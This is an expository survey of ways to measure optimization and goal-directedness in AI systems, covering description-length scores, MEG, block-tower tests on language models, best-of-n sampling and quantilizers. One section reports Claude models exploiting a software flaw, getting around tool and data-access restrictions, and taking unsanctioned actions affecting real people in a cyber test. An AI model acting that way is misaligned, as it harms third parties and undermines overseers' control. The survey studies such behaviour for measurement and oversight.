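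The difference between two states gives the measure a direction, but the measure doesn't count preparation as progress. In Altair's other example, a rocket has to bring samples back to Earth. Samples in the rocket before launch rank no higher than samples destroyed in an explosion, because neither set is on Earth. Someone also has to supply the ordering, which amounts to a goal.

If any ordering of states is allowed, every system is a strong optimizer for whatever state it ends up in. Yudkowsky addressed the same problem by requiring that the goal shorten the description of what happens. *Draft: Detecting optimization* (2023) applies a similar test to the final state, using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. Twenty heads in a row has a short description, so a coin that always lands heads is a reasonable hypothesis. Even if only one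 coin in 10,000 always lands heads, after 20 heads the coin is about 105 times as likely to be that kind as to be fair.

On this account, an easily described final state suggests that something other than chance produced it, and nobody has to name the goal in advance. But no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and "not chance" is a weak finding. A metal bar that is hot at one end settles to a uniform temperature, which is very simple to describe, and Altair accepts that passive processes like this count as optimization. To find a more substantial optimizer, Altair suggests checking whether a system pursues the same thing in other environments, and looking inside it for a criterion, sensors, and mechanisms that act on what the sensors detect.

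### Freezing one part of the system

Another proposal treats the world as a causal network, a set of quantities linked by arrows that show which affects which. It measures how much one part of the network reduces the variation in another, and it needs no ordering.

To score a thermostat, first record a normal run. Then start the room very slightly warmer and let the thermostat respond. Finally, start the room warmer again but make the thermostat repeat what it did in the normal run, so that it can't respond to the change. The score compares how much of the extra warmth is left at the end of the two altered runs:

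score = −log2 (difference left when the part responds / difference left when it is frozen)

A room is at 35 degrees, and its thermostat is set to 25. At each step, the thermostat removes 1% of the gap it measured one step earlier. If the room starts slightly warmer, about 37% of that extra warmth is left after 100 steps. With the thermostat frozen, all of it is left, so the score is about 1.45 bits. A thermostat that removes 2% per step leaves about 13% and scores 2.95 bits, roughly twice as much. The target temperature cancels out of the calculation.

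The score describes one moment in one run, which can be misleading. A real thermostat cooling a very hot room at full power scores zero, because it would cool a slightly hotter room by exactly the same amount. Adding up the share of variation removed across a range of starting temperatures gives a total. For rooms between 5 and 45 degrees, a thermostat that can change the temperature by at most 1 degree per unit of time removes 19.96 of the 40 degrees of spread in ten units of time. A thermostat with half the power removes 9.98. Unlike most of the scores so far, this total is a definite amount, but it is in degrees, so it can't be compared with a system's effect on something other than temperature.

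A system can also settle without its parts steering one another. The Lorenz equations, a simplified model of convection, have three variables, and at some settings all three decay to zero. Even then, one variable can score negative for its effect on another, because a disturbance in the second would decay faster if the first were frozen. At settings where the equations are chaotic, the scores fluctuate wildly.

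However, the measure doesn't distinguish the thermostat from the valley. In a valley full of syrup, the ball might cover 1% of its remaining distance to the bottom at each step. If the ball is nudged, about 37% of the nudge is left after 100 steps, compared with all of it if the push from the slope is frozen at its original values. The slope therefore scores 1.45 bits, the same as the thermostat.

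### Utility as description length

johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, starts from the same picture of many states ending up as few, and connects it to goals. In information theory, the most efficient code gives likely outcomes short descriptions and unlikely ones long descriptions. An outcome with probability P takes −log2(P) bits. Now choose a model of the world in which the wanted outcomes are the likely ones, and use the code that suits it. Anything that brings about the wanted outcomes shortens the average description of the world.

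Suppose there are two outcomes, a finished house with a utility of 1 and a pile of timber with a utility of 0. We can turn utilities into probabilities by raising 2 to the power of each utility and dividing by the total. The house gets 2/3 and the timber 1/3, so their descriptions take 0.585 and 1.585 bits. The house's description is 1 bit shorter because its utility is 1 higher. An action that produces the house with probability p has an expected utility of p and an average description length of 1.585 − p bits, so maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing average description length. This construction works for any utility function over a finite set of outcomes.

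A builder who raises the chance of a house from 20% to 90% saves 0.7 bits. But doubling the utilities doubles the bits, as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* found. If the house's utility doubles from 1 to 2, the model's probabilities become 4/5 for a house and 1/5 for no house, the descriptions take 0.32 and 2.32 bits, and the same builder saves 1.4 bits. With a utility of 100, the builder saves 70 bits. The post by johnswentworth notes that each utility function corresponds to a family of models, one for every positive scale. So the equivalence holds, but it doesn't give an absolute amount of optimization.

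The fall in entropy measures how much of the saving in description length comes from narrowing the outcomes. Average description length is the entropy of the outcomes plus the KL divergence of their actual probabilities from the model's. Of the 0.7 bits the builder saves, about 0.25 come from lower entropy and 0.45 from a closer match to the model. Entropy doesn't depend on the utilities, so the 0.25-bit reduction stays the same when they double, but it also doesn't show whether the narrowing favored outcomes with higher utility. Someone who made certain that the timber stayed in its pile would reduce the entropy by 0.72 bits, nearly three times as much as the builder.

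Like Yudkowsky's score, narrowing doesn't account for difficulty. A commenter, localdeity, gave the example of putting ten heavy rocks into either the top or the bottom row of a ten-by-ten wall of cubbyholes. Both narrow the arrangement by 44 bits, but the top row takes more lifting. johnswentworth replied that the extra energy could have been used to shorten descriptions elsewhere, so a full account would include that lost opportunity. localdeity was not persuaded, because the same energy might turn one huge die to a chosen face or a thousand small ones, and the thousand dice involve far more narrowing.

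### Testing a trained network

Researchers can run a version of these tests on a network without knowing its goal. They can start the mouse on many squares, move it partway through, and see whether the runs still end in the same place. Then they can replay the network's recorded moves instead of letting it respond. If the runs no longer converge, the network's responses caused the earlier convergence.

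A theorem by the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd limits how much a controller can narrow outcomes, measured as a reduction in entropy. Call a controller blind if its actions don't depend on the state of its surroundings. A controller can reduce entropy by at most the largest reduction a blind one could achieve across all starting distributions, plus the number of bits of information its own actions carry about the initial state. Suppose a coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, and the controller can only turn it over or leave it. A blind controller can't make the result more predictable, so one that always ends up with heads must have 1 bit of information about how the coin started. A ball settles at the bottom of a valley without a controller, so its settling doesn't imply any such information.

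The theorem distinguishes the ball from the thermostat only if the observer counts the slope as surroundings and the thermostat as a controller. Even then, it detects only responsiveness, and the lookup table and the heuristics respond to the mouse's position just as the searcher does. johnswentworth hoped to prove that a system which steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. In a comment under the post, Thomas Kwa noted that this was still unproved and offered $5,000 for a precise theorem and proof.

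Freezing smaller parts of a network would not reliably show which part does the steering either. In a thermostat, freezing the thermometer, the wire or the heater stops the response equally well, so each part gets the full score. A layer that merely passes on the mouse's position could score as high as the layer that chooses the route. The researcher Daniel Filan raised a similar problem with the human liver. A person needs a liver to earn money, but it is hardly an optimizer of income. Flint concluded that the question of which part does the optimizing often has no answer.

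A system can narrow outcomes more than its task requires. Suppose a room counts as tidy in any of 1,024 arrangements, and a robot always leaves it in the same one. The robot has narrowed the outcome by 10 bits more than necessary. But a simple robot with a fixed place for every object would do this, while a robot that searched for the quickest way to tidy each mess might leave the room in hundreds of different arrangements. The robot that searches less would then show more excess narrowing.

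## Can behaviour show how strongly a system pursues a goal?

A mouse that heads for the cheese and a mouse that stumbles on it end up on the same square, but over many trials their moves look different. An observer who records the moves can try to work out how strongly each mouse pursues the cheese. Two papers measure this under the name goal-directedness, but they define it differently. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how well a goal predicts what a system does. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of its ability a system uses for a goal it has been given.

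### Predicting the mouse from its goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in treating a system as having goals when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much assuming a goal improves those predictions.

Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a row of squares. Cheese lies to the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse sees which before it moves. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. An observer who assumes no goal can at best give each direction a probability of one half. An observer who assumes the mouse wants cheese can predict its moves better, but the goal alone doesn't determine how reliably the mouse goes towards it.

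MEG therefore considers every level of success the mouse could have. At each level it takes the most random policy that succeeds that often, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence. For a single decision, these policies all have the same form:

probability of an action ∝ e^(β × expected utility of the action)

The number β is called the rationality parameter. When β is zero, the policy is random. As β grows, the policy picks the best action more reliably, and a negative β makes it favour bad actions. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1, β = ln 2 fits this mouse best. The two actions then get weights of 2 and 1/2, so the odds of choosing the cheese are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

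The score compares this prediction with a random one:

MEG = average log-probability of the actions under the best-matching policy − average log-probability under a random policy

For the mouse, the first term is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. The second is ln 0.5, or −0.69. The difference is 0.19 nats (a nat is like a bit, but uses natural logarithms). A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

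In bits, these scores are 0.28 and 1. Yudkowsky's optimization power, averaged over outcomes, also gives the perfect mouse 1 bit, but it gives 0.8 bits to the 80% mouse and 0.5 to a mouse that moves at random, because the random mouse finds cheese by chance in half of its trials. MEG gives the random mouse zero because assuming a goal doesn't help predict its moves.

A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, but with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. They note that anyone who dislikes it can make the scores negative for systems that do worse than chance.

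Rescaling the utilities makes no difference either, because β adjusts to compensate. It does make a difference in a simpler method that fixes β at 1. For a mouse that always reaches the cheese, doubling the utilities then raises the average log-probability from −0.13 to −0.018, which makes the mouse seem to pursue the same goal more strongly.

### Many decisions and unknown goals

In a task with several steps, the value of an action depends on later actions, which are partly random. The algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards, giving each action a value that allows for this randomness. It uses the current β to turn these values into a policy, then compares the policy's expected utility with the real system's. It raises β if the real system does better and lowers it if the real system does worse. In the mouse example, the starting policy with β = 0 has an expected utility of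 0, while the mouse gets 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The algorithm raises β until the policy's expected utility is also 0.6, which happens at β = ln 2. The search has only one maximum, so the algorithm can't settle on the wrong value.

Scores add up over decisions, so a longer task allows a higher score. With ten decisions between four actions, the maximum is 10 × ln 4, or about 13.9 nats. A system that scores 5 nats on that task is far below the maximum, while a system that scores 0.69 nats on the single choice has reached the maximum for that task. The first score is about seven times the second, but this doesn't mean that the first system pursues its goal seven times as strongly.

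If the observer doesn't know the goal, MEG takes the highest score over a class of possible utility functions. For the mouse, this class effectively has only three members: preferring cheese, preferring no cheese and being indifferent. In larger environments, MacDermott and colleagues use a small neural network that assigns a utility to each state. They adjust its weights together with β to predict the actions as well as possible. This search can miss the maximum, so its result is a lower bound on the true score.

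The class of utility functions needs some limit, because if a utility function can refer to the system's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. Yudkowsky and Altair used description length to exclude arbitrary goals. MEG instead lets the observer specify which variables the goal may concern, such as the mouse's position but not its moves.

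### Agents and devices

Researchers designed earlier tests to determine whether a system is an agent at all. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the method of Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compares the hypothesis that a system is an agent, pursuing some goal with occasional random slips, with the hypothesis that it is "just a device". The method gives simpler goals a higher prior probability, then uses Bayes' theorem to calculate from the system's behaviour the probability that it is an agent.

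Such a probability doesn't measure how strongly the system pursues the goal. Suppose, in a simplified version, that the mouse either goes for the cheese 80% of the time or moves at random. If it goes to the cheese in 16 of 20 trials, the evidence favours the first hypothesis by about 47 to 1. If it does so in 32 of 40 trials, the ratio rises to about 2,200 to 1. The observer is now much more certain, but the mouse pursues the cheese no more strongly than before, and its MEG for a single trial is still 0.19 nats.

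*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2023) defines an agent as a system that adapts its behaviour when its environment starts to work differently. A bottle cap fails this test because it keeps its shape when someone widens the neck of the bottle. The test gives only a yes or no answer. MacDermott and colleagues also object that the result depends on which variables the observer labels as "mechanisms", the rules by which other variables behave. In the mouse example, the test finds an agent when the diagram includes such variables and none when it omits them, although both diagrams describe essentially the same situation. They concede that the older test has one advantage over MEG, because changing the environment can separate a system's real goal from something that merely coincided with it, while MEG covers only the situations the observer happens to sample.

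### Walking along a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried MEG on CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, and the squares between them are a cliff. At each step there is a 30% chance that wind also pushes the agent up one square. The goal square is worth 10 points, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

One experiment replaced a share of a good policy's moves with random ones. When one move in ten was random, MEG for the true reward was 2.4 nats. It fell to 0.95 with three in ten, 0.20 with five in ten, and below 0.01 with seven in ten or more. When the algorithm had to find a utility function itself, the scores were higher but fell in the same way, from 26.1 to 11.0, 2.9 and about 0.1.

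For an agent that made no random moves, the score for the true reward was 37.8. Making one move in ten random lowered it by about 94%, far more than the change in behaviour would suggest. This is probably because MEG models agents as making worse mistakes less often. A fairly competent agent in its model often wastes a step but seldom walks towards a cliff, whereas an agent that randomizes a tenth of its moves is equally likely to make either mistake. To match the poor results of those random moves, the model has to be much more random everywhere, so it predicts the other nine tenths badly. A low score can therefore reflect the kind of mistakes a system makes as well as their number.

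The other experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four, along the top row and the right-hand column. The agent followed an optimal policy each time.

| Length of goal region (squares) | MEG for the true reward (nats) | MEG with the utility function unknown (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

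The score for the true reward roughly halves, though it rises slightly at the last step. When more policies do well, good performance is weaker evidence that a system is trying to achieve it. The score with an unknown utility function hardly changes, because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its moves much better than the true reward does. The agent's behaviour is therefore more specific than its task requires. The next section examines the gap between the two columns as a candidate measure of this excess.

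The top row of the table also shows how far the search for a utility function can fall short. The algorithm averaged 34.3. The true reward is a utility function over squares, so a complete search would have scored at least 37.8 if the network can represent that reward.

### Performance relative to ability

Everitt and colleagues object that measures such as MEG do not separate what a system tries to do from what it is able to do. The 80% mouse may have an excellent nose and ignore it one time in five, or it may always follow a nose that is wrong one time in five. If the observer records only where the cheese was and where the mouse went, MEG is 0.19 nats in both cases.

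Their own definition of goal-directedness is the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". The formula places a system's performance on a scale between random behaviour and full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1, both mice earn 0.6 on average, and a mouse that chooses at random earns 0. The mouse with the perfect nose could earn 1, so it scores 0.6/1 = 0.6. The mouse with the unreliable nose could earn at most 0.6, so it scores 0.6/0.6 = 1. The two mice get the cheese equally often, but the second scores higher because it does as well as its nose allows.

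A score of 1 means full use of ability, 0 means random performance, and a negative score means worse than random. Nothing can perform better than its abilities allow, so Everitt and colleagues interpret a score above 1 as a sign that the researchers misjudged those abilities. The measure can therefore show that a system is using less than its full ability, but not that it is putting in more effort than a task needs.

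### Building towers

The difficult part is finding out what a system could do if it fully used its abilities. Everitt and colleagues chose tasks that divide into smaller ones, tested language models on each part, and calculated from the results how well each model should be able to do on the full task.

All the tasks use three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In the simplest task, the model has to build the highest possible tower from two of the blocks. It can measure any block any number of times, but the readings are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers record its errors.

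They then simulate the tower task 10,000 times. Each simulation adds an error drawn from the model's own record to each block's true height, then picks the two blocks that now look tallest. The average height of the resulting towers is what the model would achieve if it measured as carefully as it did when it had nothing else to do. The other end of the scale is the average height when two blocks are picked at random.

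With four blocks, random towers average 15 cm and the best possible ones 17 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to reach 16.8 cm but builds towers of only 16.2 cm. It scores 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. A model that also reaches 16.2 cm, but can't measure well enough to build higher, scores 1.

In another task, the model has the blocks' heights and must divide the blocks into two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible. The separate tests measure how many arrangements the model can generate, how accurately it calculates their heights and how well it picks the best one. These are the three parts of search, but the task score doesn't show that a model searched. Five blocks allow only 15 arrangements, and a model that found a good one by a rule of thumb would get the same score as one that compared them all.

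In a third task, the model must build the two towers step by step, with a 20% chance that any action goes wrong and a 20% chance that a passage from Wikipedia interrupts it. The last task combines measuring, planning and building.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each 30 times on every task and number of blocks. Most did not make full use of their abilities:

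- Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They appeared to fall slightly short when they had to measure the blocks, but by too little to be certain.
- The same two models scored very high on the task of building towers despite interruptions, although neither did it perfectly.
- GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost flawless at building a given arrangement when that was all they had to do. On the larger task they did no better than the others, so their scores were lower.
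- Gemini 1.5 Pro was the next closest to full use overall.

The slack often came from taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro took one reading of each of five blocks, wrote that it should probably take more, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

When the instructions told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its towers improved only slightly and stayed well below what its measuring ability allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made the towers worse.

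The models came out in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. This was supported by a test of persistence, in which the researchers asked each model to build a tower of 15 blocks, made it collapse at a certain height, and watched whether the model started again. Models that scored higher on the main tasks rebuilt more, except for the Gemini models.

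These results date from spring 2025, and companies have since released much more capable models. The study also left out the "thinking" models of the time, which reason at length before answering, because they often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

### Slack, loops and other goals

The scores reveal a shortfall only if a model uses more of its ability on the small tasks than on the large ones. If it uses equally little on both, the researchers underestimate its ability and its score rises towards 1. Everitt and colleagues argue that this can't fully explain the results, since most models did fall short on the larger tasks. They also tested whether the longer text of a large task was itself lowering the models' performance. When they led the Gemini models through the small tasks one after another in a single conversation, the models generally did better than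 on the combined task, though Gemini 1.5 Flash did not.

A low score may also mean that a model is pursuing another goal. Developers sometimes train models to give short answers and finish quickly, which conflicts with taking many careful measurements. Such a model might pursue brevity strongly and still score low on the block task, because the test measures only how strongly it pursues the goal in the instructions.

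Excess effort would not change the score. For a block 8 cm high, averaging 16 readings gives a typical error of 0.2 cm, and averaging 1,600 gives 0.02 cm. If 16 readings are enough to identify the highest blocks, a model that takes 1,600 builds the same tower and gets the same score. Everitt and colleagues use the number of readings, which would show the difference, as a second indicator of goal-directedness. But they warn that language models, especially weaker ones, sometimes get stuck repeating an action, so a thousand readings might come from a loop rather than an effort to be accurate.

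### The observer's choices

MEG doesn't need a separate test of ability, but it depends heavily on which variables the observer records. In the example of the mouse with the unreliable nose, if the observer records what the mouse smelled as well as where the cheese was, the observer can see that the mouse follows its nose every time. Its score then rises from 0.19 to 0.69 nats, although its behaviour is the same.

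Leaving out a variable can hide a goal completely. Suppose a person tells a robot to go left or right, each half the time, and the robot always obeys. If the goal can concern only where the robot ends up, the score is zero, because the robot goes left as often as right. If the goal may also refer to the instruction, the score is 0.69. Any test of a system that takes instructions therefore has to include them. MacDermott and colleagues warn against defining a language model's goal in terms of the text it writes, because that text is the model's own action and the score would be trivially high.

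MEG doesn't distinguish means from ends. If a system can affect its goal only through some intermediate variables, MEG for those variables is at least as high as MEG for the goal. For example, if a mouse must go through a particular door to reach the cheese, MEG for going through the door is at least as high as MEG for reaching the cheese. This is useful because an observer can look for evidence of a goal that lies a week ahead in what the system brings about tomorrow. But someone who knew only the score for the door might mistake going through it for the mouse's final goal.

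The score also depends on the situations the observer tests. In the maze with the cheese always in the corner, a perfect mouse with four two-way junctions on its route scores 4 bits both for wanting the cheese and for wanting the corner. Two agents whose policies differ only in their first move can also have scores that differ by any amount, because that move may lead them to spend the rest of their time in different parts of the environment.

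MacDermott and colleagues suggest that inspecting a network directly might eventually avoid some of these problems. They also hope to apply MEG to utility functions that take a network's internal states as input. A later grid-world study combines behavioural tests with probes. Currently, neither MEG nor the block-building score can distinguish between the lookup table, the heuristics and the searcher in the training mazes.

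### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

Testers see only some situations, so two systems that behave identically in tests may still differ elsewhere. If they behaved identically in every possible situation, it might not matter for safety which of them was searching. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much a system's behaviour in the situations testers see can reveal about its behaviour in the rest.

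The analysis starts with assumptions that favour the observer. The system always chooses the action it expects to work best, and its expectations are accurate in the environment where the observer watches it. The observer knows the system's utility function and has full data on what each action leads to, but can't see the system's world model, its picture of what causes what.

A hypothetical medical system chooses between treatments A and B. In the original patients, A leads to good health 60% of the time and B 40%, so the system prefers A. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both fit the original data perfectly. In one, A helps 80% of the new patients and B helps 20%, while in the other, A helps 40% and B helps 80%. The system's past behaviour is the same under both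 models, so it can't show which treatment the system will choose for the new patients.

Behaviour narrows the possibilities. The advantage the system assigns to A over B could in principle lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the table shows how far the data restrict that range under different assumptions.

| What the observer can assume | Possible advantage of A over B |
| --- | --- |
| Accurate expectations, known utility function | −0.4 to 0.8 |
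| Expectations slightly inaccurate, known utility function | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| Accurate expectations, utility closely related to the known one | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| Nothing about how the system's utility relates to the known one | −1 to 1 |

Every range includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. In the third row, the system values its own idea of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure at least 90% of the time when that measure shows a healthy patient. The last row matters most for unknown goals. If the observer assumes nothing about how the system's real utility function relates to the one on record, past behaviour gives no information about what the system will do in the new environment.

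Bellot and colleagues prove limits on predicting a system's choices, not on inferring its goals directly, but their results are still a reason to interpret behavioural scores cautiously. Even an observer who knows a competent system's goal exactly may not be able to predict what it will do, because its world model could differ from the observer's in ways that have not yet affected its behaviour. Some intentions can't be inferred from behaviour at all. For example, under one definition, a system intends to be fair if it believes that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group, and any behaviour is compatible with that belief.

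Data from several environments, including some in which the researchers have deliberately changed a variable, rule out more world models and narrow the ranges. But if the system learns that something has changed and the observer doesn't know how, the range goes back to −1 to 1.

### Agents that went past their limits

In the block tasks of 2025, models mostly did less than they could, but more recent reports describe models doing too much. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers cases in which Claude models acted on real websites and servers in ways nobody intended. The models exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, and got around restrictions on their tools or data access. The cases come from tests and Anthropic's own use of the models, not from customers, and the company considers their impact minimal.

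A system can go past a limit while pursuing the goal it was given. In an earlier report on more serious incidents during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that its models "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given", and that in some cases they tried to stop. The problem was what the models would do to solve the exercises.

These reports don't measure how strongly the models pursued their tasks. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the October report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. That share is available for a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which a model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took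 unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. This percentage shows how often the model overstepped but not how far, because a run with one minor overstep counts the same as a run with fifty serious ones.

The formula used for the block tasks would need a change to measure how far an agent goes beyond what its task requires. Suppose an agent can solve 40% of a set of exercises within the rules and 60% if it also breaks them, while random actions solve none. If "full use of its abilities" includes breaking the rules, an agent that breaks them scores 1 and an agent that respects them scores 0.67, so restraint counts as a failure to use its abilities fully. Everitt and colleagues recognize that restraint can be desirable, since it is good to make money but not by fraud. If the top of the scale is instead the best result the rules allow, the agent that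 respects them scores 1 and the one that breaks them scores 1.5. That version would detect going too far only where breaking the rules improved the result. An agent that broke into a server and found nothing useful there would still score 1.

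## How much optimization does a task require?

An agent that breaks into a server it had no need to enter has done more than its task required. To measure how much more, we need to know how much optimization the task did require. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* hypothesizes that reaching a given level of performance always takes some minimum amount of optimization. This minimum can be measured as the number of times the set of possible policies must be halved until only good enough policies remain. If 32 of 1,024 policies are good enough, the minimum is five halvings.

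The optimization a task requires can happen during training, which selects a finely tuned policy, or at run time, when the trained network selects a finely tuned action. The required minimum applies to the two combined, so a task may need a lot of optimization but no search at run time.

Most of the measures so far use random action or inaction as their zero point, but random action can't serve as the task baseline because it doesn't do the task. On the maze route with four junctions, a mouse that always finds the cheese scores 4 bits, and it needs all 4 to do so. With random action as the baseline, all of any working system's competence would count as excess.

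### The least committed way to succeed

A better candidate does the task as well as the system does, but otherwise stays as close to the default as it can. The example that follows is this reference's own illustration. A robot can leave a room in one of four states, A, B, C or D, each with a default probability of 1/4. A and B satisfy the task, and the robot always produces A. Its KL divergence from the default is

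divergence = sum over outcomes of q × log2(q/p)

where q is the probability the robot gives an outcome and p is the default probability. Only A contributes, and log2(1 ÷ 1/4) is 2 bits. The least committed way to succeed every time is to produce A and B equally often. Each then contributes 1/2 × log2(1/2 ÷ 1/4), or half a bit, so the task needs 1 bit. The robot's excess is the remaining 1 bit.

Garrabrant's proposal measures the divergence in the reverse direction, as the sum of p × log2(p/q), which is infinite whenever a system rules out an outcome that the default allows. A system that always succeeds rules out C and D, so the robot's divergence and the baseline would both be infinite, and their difference would be undefined.

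In the direction used here, the divergence of a system that always succeeds is the sum of Yudkowsky's score, which is minus the logarithm of the default probability of success, and the excess. The excess is the system's divergence from a baseline, the default distribution restricted to successful outcomes. For a less reliable system, the baseline must have the same success rate as the system. For example, a robot that produces A 90% of the time, and C and D 5% each, diverges from the default by 1.43 bits. Dividing the 90% evenly between A and B would give a divergence of 0.53 bits, so the excess is 0.90 bits.

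A score that uses only the task's own goal misses this surplus entirely, because it treats A and B as equally good.

| Robot | Score for the task's goal (bits) | Divergence from default (bits) | Excess (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Produces A out of habit | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Compares A with B by a criterion of its own and always picks A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Compares all four states, then chooses between A and B at random | 1 | 1 | 0 |
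| Produces A three times in four and B otherwise | 1 | 1.19 | 0.19 |

Habit produces surplus optimization as easily as extra search does, as it did for the tidying robot that had a fixed place for every object. The robot that compares every option has no surplus.

The excess also depends on how finely the observer describes the results. Suppose the chair can face the window or the door, equally often by default, and the robot always leaves it facing the window. An observer who records the chair's direction finds 3 bits of divergence, of which the task still needs only 1. With a detailed enough description, any perfectly repeatable machine has an enormous excess. Some of the excess may also be welcome, as when the extra bit satisfies the room owner's unstated preference for A.

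### The gap between two MEG scores

MEG, which scores how well a goal predicts behaviour, allows a similar subtraction. When the observer supplies the task's reward as the goal, the prediction comes from the most random policy that earns as much reward as the system does. The score equals how far that policy is from random action, so it is a task baseline computed over actions.

When the algorithm can choose the utility function, the score also includes any surplus that another goal can explain. Suppose the robot has four actions, one for each state of the room. The goal "A or B" leaves two actions equally likely and scores 1 bit, while the goal "A" predicts the robot's action perfectly and scores 2 bits. The difference is the same 1 bit of excess as before.

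In CliffWorld, a grid with a cliff along one edge, the gap was 10.7 nats when the goal region had two squares, 16.8 with three and 16.5 with four. MacDermott and colleagues found that the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, which produces the gap. A table listing one move for each square would do the same, so a system can show a surplus of 16.8 nats, or about 24 bits, without comparing any routes.

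The measurement is rough because the search for a utility function can miss the best one. With a single goal square, the measured gap was −3.5 nats, so an error of a few nats seems likely elsewhere too.

Random mistakes also raise the gap. When an agent made one move in ten at random, the gap was 23.7 nats, larger than for any agent that made no mistakes. The random moves lowered the score for the true reward so sharply that almost all the precision in the agent's other moves counted as surplus. A large gap can therefore come from random mistakes as well as from a goal narrower than the task.

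### Selection from outside the model

Engineers can add a known amount of selection to a model by drawing n answers, scoring them with a reward function and keeping the best. The usual formula for how far this "best-of-n" sampling moves the answers away from the model's ordinary ones is

divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n nats

The formula can be derived by giving every possible answer a rank between 0 and 1, so that a single random answer is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n random answers has rank u with probability density n × u^(n−1), because any of the n could be the best and the other n − 1 must all rank lower. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density, which is ln n + (n − 1) × (the average of ln u). The average of ln u for the best of n is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats (2.6 bits). Once n is large,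 doubling it adds about 1 bit.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. It assumes that the draws never repeat. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The best of 16 draws is bad only once in 65,536 times, so the true divergence is just under ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. It stays below ln 2 however large n becomes, while the formula's value keeps growing. The formula is accurate when n is not too large and every output is very unlikely, as long texts usually are.

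The counterexample shows that selection can take more work without having much more effect. A sampler that drew outputs one at a time and stopped at the first good one would need two draws on average. A sampler that always draws 16 does eight times as much work on average, but its results are barely different. The surplus would appear only in a count of the draws, not in the results' divergence from the default.

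A quantilizer limits how strongly an agent selects for high-scoring actions. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it as an alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person would be likely to take, ranks the actions by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) calls this fraction q and states that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution. The divergence from the base distribution is therefore at most log2(1/q) bits, which is 3.3 bits for q = 0.1.

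The cap on probability also caps expected harm. If people would take some ruinous action one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes it at most one time in 100,000. But the caps multiply over repeated choices. After ten independent choices, a particular sequence of actions can be 10^10 times as likely as in the base distribution. Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

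In the four-outcome example, a quantilizer with q = 1/2 picks at random between A and B, so it exactly matches the task baseline. With q = 1/4, it has to break the tie between them and may always produce A. To avoid a surplus, its designer must already know what share of the possible actions would complete the task.

Carey also found that the guarantee holds if the stated utility can overrate an action by any amount but underrate it by only a limited amount. If it can underrate actions without limit, either copying the demonstrations or maximizing gives a better guarantee. Carey then tested quantilizers in three games with a misleading reward. In all three, they got higher true scores than agents trained to maximize the misleading reward. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the game with a hopping robot, and only at q = 0.01. In the other two they did somewhat worse than imitation,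 even though one of these, a pinball game, was the only game in which the guarantee applied.

Best-of-n and quantilizers measure or limit selection among finished options. Anything that happens inside the model is part of the baseline, so the best-of-n formula gives zero for n = 1 even if the model compared a thousand plans before producing its one answer.

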